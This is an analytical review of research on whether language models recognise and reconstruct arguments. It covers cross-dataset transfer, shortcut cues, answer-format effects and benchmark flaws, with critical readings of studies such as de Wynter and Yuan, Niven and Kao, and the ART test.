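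If the models had been relying on the connections between statements, the deletion should have lowered their scores sharply. The table gives each model's average macro F1 with and without the deleted words. The "one dataset" columns average all 289 results, including the 17 in which a model was tested on the dataset it was trained on. The "pooled" columns come from a second experiment, in which each model was trained on 16 datasets and tested on the seventeenth.

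| Model | One dataset, full text | One dataset, after deletion | Pooled, full text | Pooled, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

After training on one dataset, RoBERTa lost no points, and BERT and DistilBERT lost at most two. Only WRAP's drop was statistically significant. Feger and colleagues conclude that the three general-purpose models show no clear ability to recognise arguments in general.

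These averages are weak evidence on their own, because a score of 0.57 cannot fall far when guessing scores 0.50. The scores on the home datasets are stronger evidence because they start much higher. The best of the four models fell from an average of 0.79 to 0.73 on those datasets when half the words were removed, so it kept most of its advantage over guessing. On the earnings calls the best score rose from 0.68 to 0.69, and on the UKP corpus it fell only from 0.79 to 0.78. A good score on UKP, one of the two collections that Pietroń and colleagues used to test GPT-5.2, therefore does not require any of the words that signal how statements connect.

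Content words can carry the reason itself, so a model that relies on them is not necessarily using a shortcut. A person who saw only "council close old bridge" and "inspectors found cracks piers" could probably guess that the first was a proposal and the second a reason for it, because they could still infer the danger of cracked piers. Feger and colleagues did not separate out arguments that lack words such as "because", which they assumed were rare, and they acknowledge that such arguments probably depend on content. The deletion test therefore shows that the models could do without connecting words, while their poor transfer to other datasets suggests that they were using the content words as topic labels. A model that followed the reasons should have been able to do so in other datasets too.

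### Five phrases that gave the labels away

The AEC dataset contains 5,375 sentences from an online debate site, on topics such as evolution and gun control. A weakness is that the labels depend on five signals in the text: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that".

The best model scored 0.96 on AEC, the highest score on any of the 17 datasets. After the deletion, which removes most of these signals, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.59. Models trained on AEC scored at most 0.63 on any other dataset, and below 0.50 on some. Models trained on the other 16 datasets also did poorly on AEC, scoring only 0.51 to 0.57.

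The five phrases have little to do with whether a sentence gives a reason. None of them occurs in the bridge passage, so a program that had learned only this rule would label all four sentences "no argument". It would label "If you need the bus, it stops by the bridge" as an argument.

AEC also makes WRAP's results harder to interpret. Feger and colleagues take WRAP's larger drop after the deletion as a sign that it had learned something about how arguments work. But deleting every "because" and "so" lowers the score whether a model was using those words to follow an inference or only counting them.

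### What improved transfer

Training aimed at the task helped somewhat. Two of the three researchers had built WRAP for an earlier study of arguments on Twitter, with extra training to group tweets that draw an inference separately from tweets that only pass on information. WRAP had the best score in 133 of the 289 pairings, against 58 for BERT, the runner-up.

Some of that lead may come from familiarity with Twitter. One of the 17 datasets, TACO, consists of tweets, and the same two researchers built it. In the pooled experiment WRAP scored 0.76 on TACO, while the other models scored between 0.55 and 0.65. Without TACO, WRAP's average lead over RoBERTa falls from 1.3 points to 0.7.

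Pooled training raised every model's score by five to eight points. It also made BERT and RoBERTa more sensitive to the deletion, which cost each of them three points. We would expect this if mixing topics made topic words less useful, so that the models had to use the rest of the sentence. However, the pooled models also had 16 times as much training text, and the study does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

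The gain varied by dataset. On the earnings calls, the best pooled model came within two points of the 0.68 reached by a model trained on those calls. On a collection of computer graphics papers, it scored 25 points below a model trained on those papers.

### How much is a clash of definitions

Some of the models' failures may arise because the 17 datasets define "argument" differently. Eleven of them label claims. Sentence 2 of the bridge passage contains a premise but no claim, so a strict annotator for one of those datasets would mark it "no argument". An annotator for the UKP corpus would mark it an argument, because that corpus counts evidence or reasoning for or against a topic. Even among the eleven, some treat any argumentative statement as a claim, while others require a conclusion or a stance.

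Feger and colleagues see signs of this clash in the errors. Across all the models, 22% of test sentences were arguments that the model missed, and 13% were non-arguments that it labelled as arguments. A model that has learned one dataset's narrow notion of an argument will miss kinds of argument that other datasets include.

A 2026 competition made it possible to separate the effect of the labels from that of the text. Touché, a yearly series of contests on argument technology, asked teams to build systems that decide whether a sentence is an argument. Touché's *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026) describes the data. The teams trained and tuned their systems on ten of Feger and colleagues' datasets, including the persuasive essays and the US presidential debates. The organisers then ranked the systems on 340 sentences from an anonymised version of TACO. Each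 sentence had its original label, a label under the essay guidelines and a label under the debate guidelines.

The table shows macro F1 for four of the eight entries. The "new labels" column is the average of the three to its right.

| System | Ten public datasets | New labels | TACO's own rules | Essay rules | Debate rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a step that extracts context | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
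| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) with refined prompts | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral (7 billion) | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The fine-tuned Mistral scored 0.51 on tweets labelled by rules it had not trained on, and 0.62 and 0.65 on the same tweets labelled by rules it had trained on. Conflicting definitions can therefore lower a model's score by more than ten points, and some of the poor transfer in the 2025 study must come from them.

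The text mattered about as much. Mistral scored 0.79 on the essays but 0.62 on tweets labelled under the essay rules, and 0.76 on the debates but 0.65 on tweets labelled under the debate rules. The definition is the same within each comparison, so most of the drop must come from the change of text. The comparisons rely on 340 tweets, and different annotators may read the same guidelines differently, so differences of a few points mean little.

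### Large language models without fine-tuning

The fine-tuned Mistral scored best of the eight entries on the ten public datasets but worst on the new labels. GPT-5.2, working from a prompt, scored best on the new labels and second worst on the public datasets. Fine-tuning evidently taught Mistral patterns in the public datasets that did not carry over to tweets, so anyone choosing a system by its score on those datasets would have picked the one that did worst on the new labels.

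Contamination can also inflate the scores of prompted models. It occurs when a model's training text already contained the test sentences and their labels. Many of these collections have been public for years, including the UKP and Args.me collections that *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* used to test GPT-5.2. Contamination does not seem to explain GPT-5.2's results in the competition, since the model did worse on the ten public datasets than on the new labels. However, the highest of its three scores on the tweets, 0.84, was for TACO's original labels, which predate the competition, so some contamination there remains possible.

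GPT-5.2 also scored 0.91 on AEC, the dataset with the five signals. The organisers supplied each dataset's published paper and any annotation guidelines, so a system could have found the rule there. Whether GPT-5.2 did that or had already seen the labels, its AEC score measures how well it reproduced a labelling convention.

No published study appears to have run the deletion test on prompted large language models. The closest is a 2026 experiment on fallacies, which tests for a shortcut based on an argument's pattern rather than particular words. For example, an argument about the climate that cites an authority is reasonable if the authority is a climatologist, but commits the fallacy of appeal to authority if it is a talk-show host. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, found almost no reasonable arguments of this kind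 in the standard tests. Only 3 of the 183 non-fallacious items they sampled properly used the same pattern as one of the fallacies. A program could score well on such a test by flagging every appeal to an authority.

Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two arguments on the same topic as each fallacious comment in CoCoLoFa, a collection of news comments. One was a sound argument with the same pattern as the comment, and the other was a control argument with a different pattern. Human judges checked a sample of 72 sound arguments and confirmed 67. The researchers then asked three models to name the fallacy, if any, without reasoning step by step.

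The pattern affected all three models. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the sound argument the label of the original fallacy 31 percentage points more often than it gave that label to the control. The gap was about 46 points for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 for Qwen3.6-27B. Neither the topic nor the style of machine-written text can explain these gaps, because the sound arguments and the controls share both.

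Singh and colleagues conclude that the models recognise which pattern an argument uses, and that the tests score this as detecting fallacies, but some of their own data complicates that conclusion. When they asked only whether an argument was fallacious, all three models flagged the new sound arguments less often than the ordinary non-fallacious comments in CoCoLoFa, by about 8 points for Sonnet 5, 26 for Qwen and 33 for Haiku. When asked about types, Sonnet 5 and Haiku had flagged the sound arguments about 13 points more often than the comments. Singh and colleagues explain that having to name a type forces a model to choose one, and a sound argument from an expert resembles one of the available types, whereas a stray comment does not.

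## What happens when only the answer format changes

When Singh and colleagues asked models to name a fallacy instead of only saying whether there was one, both the question and the answer format changed, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. In *I'd Like to Have an Argument, Please*, de Wynter and Yuan (2023) gave two OpenAI models the same tasks repeatedly, varying only how the text appeared in the prompt and how the models had to write their answers. The scores ranged from close to those of the best specialised systems to worse than guessing. De Wynter and Yuan concluded that the models were not reasoning about the arguments, even when they scored well.

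### Reviews and replies

The texts come from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its peer reviews online. For *APE*, Cheng, Bing and colleagues (2020) collected 4,764 reviews and the rebuttals in which the papers' authors replied to them. Reviews average 21 sentences and rebuttals 20. Five professional annotators marked the arguments in both and linked each argument in a review to the part of the rebuttal that answers it.

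In this dataset, "argument" in a review covers only comments that are not positive, such as criticisms, suggestions and questions. In a rebuttal, it covers the passages that respond to them. "The method is sound because the proofs are complete" contains a claim and a premise, but it would not count as an argument in a review because it is positive. A reviewer's question about how a model handles irregular hospital visits does count, although it has no premise. In the worked example in de Wynter and Yuan's prompts, an argument even begins with a reviewer admitting to knowing nothing about the subject. A model could understand a review and still not guess these conventions.

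De Wynter and Yuan gave the models two tasks. In tagging, the model decides which sentences belong to arguments and where each argument begins. It labels whole sentences, instead of words, with the usual B, I and O tags. In argument pair extraction, or pairing, the model matches each of the reviewer's points with the authors' reply to it.

In 65.5% of the review-rebuttal pairs, Cheng and colleagues' annotators could match the review's points to the rebuttal's without fully understanding the content, for example because the authors had copied the criticism into their reply. In 29% they had to understand the content, and the rest had no points to match.

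### Six ways to write one answer

The bridge passage shows how similar the tagging formats look to a human reader. Suppose sentences 1 and 2 form one argument and the engineer's reply in sentence 4 forms another.

| What the model receives | What it must return | Correct answer for the bridge passage | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Copied sentences, with a marker before each new argument | Marker, sentence 1, sentence 2, marker, sentence 4 | Lowest |
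| Text with numbered lines | Line numbers, with the first line of each argument in parentheses | (1) 2 (4) | Low |
| Text | Line numbers | (1) 2 (4) | Medium |
| Text | Tags | B I O B | Medium-high |
| Text and meaning graphs | Tags | B I O B | High |
| Meaning graphs only | Tags | B I O B | Highest |

A meaning graph represents a sentence as a network of concepts. For "Inspectors found cracks", it links the act of finding to the inspectors, who did it, and to the cracks, which they found. The last column gives de Wynter and Yuan's ranking, which they describe as arbitrary.

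For pairing, the models had to return copied sentences, line numbers or a binary matrix. The matrix has a row for every sentence of the review and a column for every sentence of the rebuttal. A cell contains 1 if its two sentences belong to matching points and 0 otherwise. The matrix for a review and rebuttal of average length has about 420 digits.

The models were the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. In *Have my arguments been replied to?*, Bao, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained the specialised system on this dataset.

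| System | Tagging | Pairing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, copied text | 39.86 | 18.58 |
| GPT-3, line numbers | 62.00 | 20.15 |
| GPT-4, copied text | 64.51 | 53.84 |
| GPT-4, line numbers | 70.63 | 49.85 |
| GPT-4, binary matrix | | 9.88 |
| Best specialised system | 72.43 | 39.92 |
| Random guessing | about 33 | 14 |

The pairing scores for GPT-4 and the specialised system probably aren't comparable, although GPT-4's is 14 points higher. The specialised system gets credit only for whole arguments and whole pairs, so one misplaced boundary can make it miss a pair. De Wynter and Yuan turned GPT-4's answers into a matrix and seem to have scored each cell separately, which is more lenient. Another specialised system, from 2021, scores 32.81 on whole pairs but 52.60 on single cells, which is close to GPT-4's score. The tagging scores have the same problem, since random guessing could reach 33 only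 if every sentence counted separately, so GPT-4 was probably more than two points behind at tagging.

### Why de Wynter and Yuan concluded that the models were not reasoning

Someone who knows which sentences of the bridge passage are arguments will pick the same sentences whether asked to copy them out, list their numbers or tag them. De Wynter and Yuan expected the same of a model that understood the task. But GPT-4's tagging scores fell as the formats became more abstract, although they stayed above chance even when the model saw only meaning graphs. De Wynter and Yuan inferred that the high scores in the easier formats did not come from understanding.

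The number of solved examples in the prompt also affected scores, which peaked at about four examples and then declined. More examples should make a task clearer, so de Wynter and Yuan took the decline as a sign that the models were poor at inferring a rule from examples.

When GPT-4 wrote out its steps before answering, its scores hardly varied with the answer format, and in most formats they were higher than without the steps. De Wynter and Yuan did not treat this as a strength of GPT-4, because they attributed the stability to the fixed routine their prompt had shown it, which was to read a line, comment on it and give the tag.

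### Finding the answer and writing it down

GPT-4's score of 9.88 for the binary matrix mostly reflects trouble with the format. When GPT-4 answered with line numbers instead, the researchers' program converted them into a matrix, which scored 49.85. GPT-4 could supply the information in the matrix but could not write it out as hundreds of digits. Leaving out a single digit could shift the rest of the row into the wrong columns.

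GPT-4's score of 9.88 is lower than the random score of 14. If the guesser tosses a coin for every cell, a score of 14 means that about 8% of the cells contain a 1. Filling every cell with a 1 would then give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.08 and an F1 of about 15. GPT-4's score therefore cannot be a fair measure of how well it matched criticisms to replies.

De Wynter and Yuan accepted a copied sentence only if it matched the original exactly, so a model that found the right sentence but corrected a typo in it got no credit. This may explain part of GPT-3's 22-point gain at tagging when it switched from copying to line numbers. The gain also contradicts the ranking, which treats copying as less abstract than line numbers and so predicts a higher score for copying.

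To tag a text, the model must keep its place while writing one letter per sentence without mentioning the sentences, and if it skips one, all the later tags shift. The step-by-step routine removes this difficulty because the model quotes each sentence just before tagging it. GPT-4's stable scores with written steps may therefore mean that it could recognise the arguments in every format but needed help keeping its place. This explanation fits the results at least as well as de Wynter and Yuan's, though it does not show that GPT-4 was reasoning. In the prompt's worked example, the step for one sentence consists only of a note that the sentence is unrelated to an argument and so gets an O.

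The wording of the instructions also changed. Under the prompts in the appendix to the 2023 version, the model has to return every line that is part of an argument when copying, but mark every line in the passage when tagging. De Wynter and Yuan also did not test the formats on people. People would probably do well with line numbers and make many mistakes in a 420-digit matrix, but those mistakes would not show that they could not follow a review.

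### What the statistics can show

De Wynter and Yuan used Welch's t-test, which tests whether two averages differ, to compare GPT-4's predictions in different formats. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true averages were equal. When they compared tags with line numbers, p was below 0.05 without written steps and about 0.77 with them. They took the larger value to show that the two sets of predictions were the same. In another comparison, where p was about 0.39, they wrote that they rejected the hypothesis that the distributions were distinct.

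A t-test cannot show that two averages are equal. Suppose one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 50%. If ten tosses of the first give six heads and ten tosses of the second give five, the p-value is about 0.67, even though the coins differ. A large p-value means only that the data would not be surprising if the averages were equal.

De Wynter and Yuan tested on 474 review-rebuttal pairs, so their averages probably were close. But two sets of answers can have the same average and differ on every sentence. If one format tagged the bridge passage B I O B and another tagged it I B B O, the averages would be identical, whatever numbers stood for the tags. Counting how often a sentence kept its tag when the format changed, and correcting for chance with kappa, would have measured stability directly.

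The evidence from the number of examples is also thin. GPT-3's prompt had room for only about four, so the decline after four must come from GPT-4. De Wynter and Yuan always used the first examples in the development set, so the later ones may have been less helpful. Each example was also a whole passage, and as many as 44 fitted into a tagging prompt, so the question came after a very long text. De Wynter and Yuan did not see the decline when the model wrote out its steps. Examples also lowered the scores of the newer GPT-4o when Guida and colleagues asked it to tell support from attack.

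De Wynter and Yuan's interpretation also leaves the models few ways to pass. They treated unstable scores as evidence against reasoning and attributed stable scores with written steps to a template. Only stable scores without written steps could have counted in the models' favour, and even then, they point out, the models might have seen the dataset in training.

### Format tests on newer models

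Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. The closest tests use other tasks, and several of them distinguish failing at the task from failing at the answer format.

Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, gave three small open models school maths problems. The models were told to answer either in plain language or in JSON, a notation with labelled fields that programs can read. In a further condition, software blocked any output that would break the JSON format. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and how often the models produced valid JSON without that software.

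| Model | Plain language | JSON requested | JSON valid when requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.5 | 61.4 | 66.9 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6 | 74.8 | 93.3 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 | 51.8 | 64.7 | 75.7 |

Qwen3-8B lost 29 points when it had to write JSON itself and recovered all of them when software handled the formatting, so it could still do the arithmetic. The other two models recovered only part of their losses. Llama remained about seven points below its plain-language score, so the format probably interfered with its arithmetic too.

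Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, ran an experiment similar to de Wynter and Yuan's ladder. They asked four open models to mark parts of a text, such as people's names or grammatical errors. The models had to copy the text with tags around those parts, give the positions of each part's first and last characters, or give those positions with position numbers already inserted in the text. These are the F1 scores of Llama 3.3 70B, in per cent.

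| Task | Tags in copied text | Character positions | Character positions, numbered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 82.8 | 27.7 | 70.0 |
| Grammatical errors | 34.7 | 8.5 | 16.4 |
| Word patterns | 79.5 | 36.6 | 84.4 |

On grammatical errors, the newer Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 52.9 with tags, 9.4 with bare positions and 48.3 with numbered text. Numbering helps because the model no longer has to count, not because it understands grammar better. Language models count badly because they read text in chunks that do not line up with letters. GPT-4's best format for tagging also used numbered lines.

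Semin and colleagues also give an example of a copying error. One French sentence, translated into English, contained the place name "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen. Llama returned "Saint-Gaudens", and the program could not find that string in the text. The model had found the right name but would have got no credit under an exact-match rule.

Tagging each word or sentence has also worked poorly outside these experiments. Semin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of fallacies in social media posts, in which the researchers dropped B, I and O tags after poor results and did better by numbering the words. *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?* (2025) cites similarly weak results for using such tags to find biomedical names.

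Stronger models' scores seem to drop less when the answer format changes. *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) compares three answer formats for finding names in biomedical text. GPT-4o-mini scored between 71.3 and 77.6 depending on the format, and the larger GPT-4o scored between 80.1 and 82.7. In *LitXBench* (2026), a test of extracting data from materials-science papers, GPT-5.2 scored 0.97 whether it wrote a material's composition as a line of text or as program code. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.97 and 0.98 in the two formats, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 and 0.97, a difference smaller than the margin of error on the first score.

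*The Format Tax* (2026) reports that structured output lowered reasoning and writing scores in every open-weight model it covers, while recent closed models were largely unaffected. Letting a model reason freely and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) finds that a formatting technique that is harmless to strong models can severely harm weak ones. It also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

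None of these studies tests whether GPT-5.2 or a similar model would tag the same review sentences in every answer format. The closest evidence on arguments comes from the UKP test, where GPT-5.2's answers varied somewhat between prompts that differed in length and in whether they asked for a letter or for words.

De Wynter and Yuan's warning that a score from a single format can badly understate what a model recognises still holds, since GPT-4's pairing score was 53.84 or 9.88 depending on the format. Anyone who uses a model to label arguments should try several formats and check that the labels agree. Their evidence also supports the limited claim that the 2023 models could not reliably carry what they recognised from one format to another. It does not support the claim that the models were not reasoning, because a model that reasoned well but lost count of the lines would have produced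 the same pattern.

Even a perfectly stable score would not have settled whether the models can reason about arguments. De Wynter and Yuan concede that "recognizing an argument is not the same as deciding its quality", but argue that a model's judgements about arguments cannot be trusted if it cannot recognise them. On this view, recognition is necessary for reasoning but not sufficient. In the pairing task, for example, a model gets full marks for matching a criticism with a reply that dodges it, even if the model does not notice the evasion. De Wynter and Yuan have since tested models on whole debates, which involve more than recognition.

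## Supplying a missing premise, step or conclusion

A model can match a criticism with its reply by finding two passages on the same subject, because the text contains both. The warrant of the bridge argument is unstated, so the model has to work it out.

Logic can show whether an argument is still missing a part. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) represents a stated argument as a pair (P, c), where P is the set of premises and c is the conclusion. An analyst adds unstated premises, which form a set Δ, until P and Δ together entail c, meaning that c must be true if all the premises are. In the bridge argument, P contains only sentence 2, and c is sentence 1. Adding "A bridge with cracked piers is unsafe" and "The council should close any unsafe bridge" completes the argument.

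A worthless answer can also pass this check. "If inspectors found cracks in two piers, the council should close the bridge" completes the argument, but it only repeats the step it should explain. "If the bridge is painted green, the council should close it" completes the resident's argument about the paint in the same way. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* therefore uses entailment only as a mechanical test of completeness, and limits what an analyst may add by using a catalogue of common argument patterns.

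### Choosing between two warrants

Many different additions can complete an argument, so a test cannot list every right answer. Earlier researchers had asked people to write the missing warrants in online debates, but the answers varied so much that only a preliminary analysis was possible. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by giving the model a choice between two warrants that lead to opposite claims.

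In one example, a commenter argues that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence. Crowd workers made the same reason support the opposite claim by adding "Most house cats don't face enemies". They then changed that sentence as little as possible so that it supported the original claim, producing "Most house cats face enemies". The model sees the reason, the original claim and both added sentences, called warrants, and picks the warrant that supports the claim. The two warrants share most of their words, so matching topics should not help.

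The right answer is what the arguer must be assuming, even if it is false. One commenter argues that marijuana is not a gateway drug because milk isn't one either, even though most people drink it as children. The correct warrant is "milk is similar to marijuana", and the wrong one is the true statement "milk is not marijuana".

The workers started from 5,000 reader comments on the New York Times website and ended with 1,970 items. The 173 people who answered a sample of them scored 79.8% on average, and those with extensive training in reasoning or logic scored 90.9%. Knowing the topic made no significant difference. The best program scored 56%, and guessing would score 50%.

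Two years later, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT on the task in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. Its best run out of 20 scored 77%, three points below the human average, and its median run scored 71%. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the world knowledge to do this well, so they looked for cues in the wording.

The strongest cue was the word "not". It appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of the items, and that warrant was the right one in 61% of those cases. Phrases such as "cannot" and "will not" also helped, as did common words such as "is" and "do". Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the reason or the claim, which left no argument to understand. Its best run still scored 71%. Separately, adding back the reason raised the best score to 75%, and adding back the claim raised it to 73%. They added these gains of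 four and two points to the 71% and concluded that cues explained the full 77%.

That sum is rough, because it combines the best runs of separate experiments. The cue "not" was also much weaker in the test items, where the warrant containing it was right only 52% of the time. BERT must therefore have relied mostly on other cues there.

Niven and Kao's better evidence comes from a mirrored version of the dataset. For every item, they added a copy with the opposite claim, which made the other warrant correct. In one original item, paraphrased in the table, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it.

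| | Original item | Mirrored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google's monopoly isn't harmful | Google's monopoly is harmful |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Correct warrant | Rival search engines don't send their users to Google | Every rival sends its users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Every rival sends its users to Google | Rival search engines don't send their users to Google |

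Any rule that ignores the claim gives the same answer to both items in a mirrored pair, so it gets exactly one right. BERT averaged 50% on the mirrored test, and its best run scored 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that it had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for BERT trained on items where cues helped predict the answer, but it does not show that no model could learn the task. Training on mirrored items did raise BERT above chance, although Niven and Kao attributed that to cues in the combination of claim and warrant.

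In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave the original task to small Qwen models with four to eight billion parameters.

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 |
| BERT, best run | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, not trained on the task | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, not trained on the task | 71.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on the task | 91.7 |
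| Qwen3 8B, trained to reconstruct arguments and then on the task | 92.6 |
| People, average | 79.8 |
| People with extensive training in reasoning | 90.9 |

Qwen3 8B matched trained people, but only after training on items that contain the same cues BERT had used. Models not trained on the task scored lower, at 70% to 72%, but their scores are harder to attribute to those cues because they had no training items to learn them from. The items have been public for years, though, so they may have been in the models' pretraining data. Testing models on the mirrored version would help separate skill from reliance on cues, but Ryu and colleagues' main results do not include it. Ajjour and colleagues also included the task in ArgBench and tested models as large as GPT-4.1, but their main results average its scores with those from four tasks on fallacies and argument patterns.

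### Four ways to combine premises and conclusions

A longer argument can lack a conclusion or a middle step as well as a warrant. *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) introduces ART, a test built around these gaps. Its 112,212 multiple-choice questions come from seven collections of annotated arguments, including the persuasive essays, medical abstracts, computer graphics papers and transcripts of *Question Time*, a British political panel show. The questions form sixteen tasks, grouped by four kinds of argument structure.

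| Structure | Example | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | The piers are cracked, so the bridge is unsafe, so the council should close it | Which statement is the middle step? |
| Linked | The piers are cracked, and cracked piers make a bridge unsafe, so the bridge is unsafe | Which premise completes the pair? |
| Convergent | The council should close the bridge because the piers are cracked, and also because the deck is rotten | Which statement is a separate reason? |
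| Divergent | The piers are cracked, so the council should close the bridge and should also raise its repair budget | What else does this premise support? |

*CHECKWHY* (2024), a dataset for checking claims about causes, represents a linked argument as P₁ ∧ P₂ → C and a convergent one as P₁ ∨ P₂ → C, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". If the engineer is right that the cracks are only in the plaster, the linked argument in the table fails, while the convergent one is still supported by the rotten deck. A warrant and the premise it connects to a claim also form a linked argument.

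For each question, a program removed one or two statements from an annotated argument and offered five options for each gap. The four wrong options were other statements from the same text, drawn at random. In one question, the premise is that airport departure boards usually update minute by minute, and the model must choose the conclusion it supports. The right option is that notifying passengers isn't much of a problem at most airports. The model is prompted to give only the number of its answer.

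Gemechu and colleagues describe many of the ART questions as enthymemes made by removing part of a complete argument, with the removed part as the answer key. But their sample prompts include the whole argument, even the supposedly missing statement. A model therefore has to work out which visible sentence fills a given role, which is closer to linking statements than to supplying an unstated warrant. A low ART score is evidence that a model has trouble with argument structure, but a high score would not show that it can supply what a writer left out.

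### Scores below guessing

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, did best. Gemechu and colleagues report average F1 scores of 54.38 on serial arguments, 49.52 on linked, 52.60 on convergent and 27 on divergent. These figures do not match the plain averages of GPT-4o's scores on the separate collections, which are about 59, 58, 44 and 28. By the plain averages, it did much worse on convergent arguments than on linked ones. DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before answering, came close behind.

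Gemechu and colleagues compare these scores with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. They conclude that language models do not understand argumentative structures and do worse than random guessing on slightly harder ones.

Five of the sixteen tasks, however, ask for two missing statements, each with its own list of five options. Random guessing would get both right 4% of the time. The smaller models' scores are consistent with counting a question as correct only when both answers are right. For example, Llama 3.1 70B scored 20.56% on the 180 two-part linked questions from the 2016 US presidential debates, which matches 37 correct answers out of 180.

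The table averages GPT-4o's scores over the collections that include each task.

| Missing part | One missing | Two missing |
|---|---|---|
| Middle step of a serial argument | 67.2 | 30.5 |
| Premise of a linked argument | 73.0 | 47.2 |
| Premise of a convergent argument | 44.8 | 32.2 |
| Conclusion of a divergent argument | 35.4 | 16.1 |
| Guessing | 20 | 4 |

GPT-4o scores well above chance in every row. Part of its drop in accuracy from one missing statement to two is expected, because a model that finds one linked premise 73% of the time would find two about 53% of the time if the two answers were independent.

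Gemechu and colleagues tested larger models on one of the two-part tasks, in which the model must choose both premises of a convergent argument. GPT-4o scored 32.18 and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 41.96. Llama 3.1 scored 18.73 with 405 billion parameters and 9.98 with 70 billion. The 18.73 is more than four times the 4% expected from guessing, though Gemechu and colleagues call it worse than random.

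The sample question for this task also has a flaw. The conclusion is that Britain needs an emergency insulation programme, and "we want to cut emissions" appears in the lists of options for both premises. It is the correct answer for the first premise and would be a perfectly good answer for the second, but only "we want to cut fuel poverty" counts as correct there.

Some scores are lower than random guessing would produce. Three small models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, scored 0 on all seven collections when they had to find another way to reach the same conclusion. Picking numbers at random would have got dozens of these questions right. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.4 at picking the conclusion that a premise supports on a collection of short argumentative texts, but 43.6 on the same task with comments on a debt-collection rule.

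Weak reasoning can lower a score to chance but not to zero, so a score near zero means either that the model systematically avoided the right answer or that the questions or the marking were faulty. The short texts contain five statements on average, but a question that gives one statement and offers five others needs at least six, so many of these questions cannot have had the intended form.

Even some of GPT-4o's results look suspect. One sample question, from a medical abstract, gives the finding that 9% of patients on a glaucoma drug had an allergic reaction, and asks what this supports besides the conclusion that the drug is safe and effective. Only one of the five options mentions allergic responses. Yet GPT-4o scored just 15.4 on questions of this type from medical abstracts, which is worse than guessing, although it usually picks the right conclusion in the same abstracts.

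Other questions were too easy. On the computer graphics papers, GPT-4o scored 90.47 on serial arguments and 86.38 on convergent ones. These papers average 324 statements each, compared with 5 to 26 for texts in the other collections. Gemechu and colleagues explain that wrong options drawn at random from such long texts tend to be about something else, so a model can find the right one by its subject. This may account for GPT-4o's score, but DeepSeek-R1 scored only 56.78 on the same serial questions, lower than its score on the much shorter comments about debt collection.

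The answer key is also open to dispute, so a model that scored 100 would reproduce one set of annotations even where another careful annotator would disagree. The original annotators agreed with a kappa of about 0.6, which Gemechu and colleagues take as the upper limit for a model. On a five-option question, that corresponds to matching answers 68% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the annotators chose among many more statements and nobody gave the ART questions to people. GPT-4o averaged 74 on the simplest task, picking the conclusion that a single premise supports.

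Annotators also find it hard to tell linked arguments from convergent ones. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), which describes how the essays were annotated, notes that the distinction is often ambiguous in real texts and leaves it to later analysis. ART nevertheless counts all of the essays' multi-premise arguments as convergent. More than four in ten of its questions about convergent premises come from the essays, and some of the reasons it treats as independent probably depend on each other.

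These results support a narrower conclusion than Gemechu and colleagues draw. In 2024, GPT-4o could often find the statement that filled a gap in an argument without writing out any steps, but it did worse when it had to fill two gaps at once. The smaller models' scores are too unreliable to show what those models understood.

### Writing the missing part

Gemechu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write the missing part itself. Two doctoral students judged 95 of its answers and accepted any statement that suited the gap, even if it differed from the original. GPT-4o scored 25.8, although the students agreed only moderately (kappa 0.44). Its usual mistake was to copy a statement from elsewhere in the argument, or join several together, instead of writing one that fitted. Gemechu and colleagues see this as more evidence that models rely on superficial patterns. However, if these prompts also included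 the whole argument, the missing statement was in front of the model, so copying a sentence was a reasonable way to answer and the mistake was copying the wrong one.

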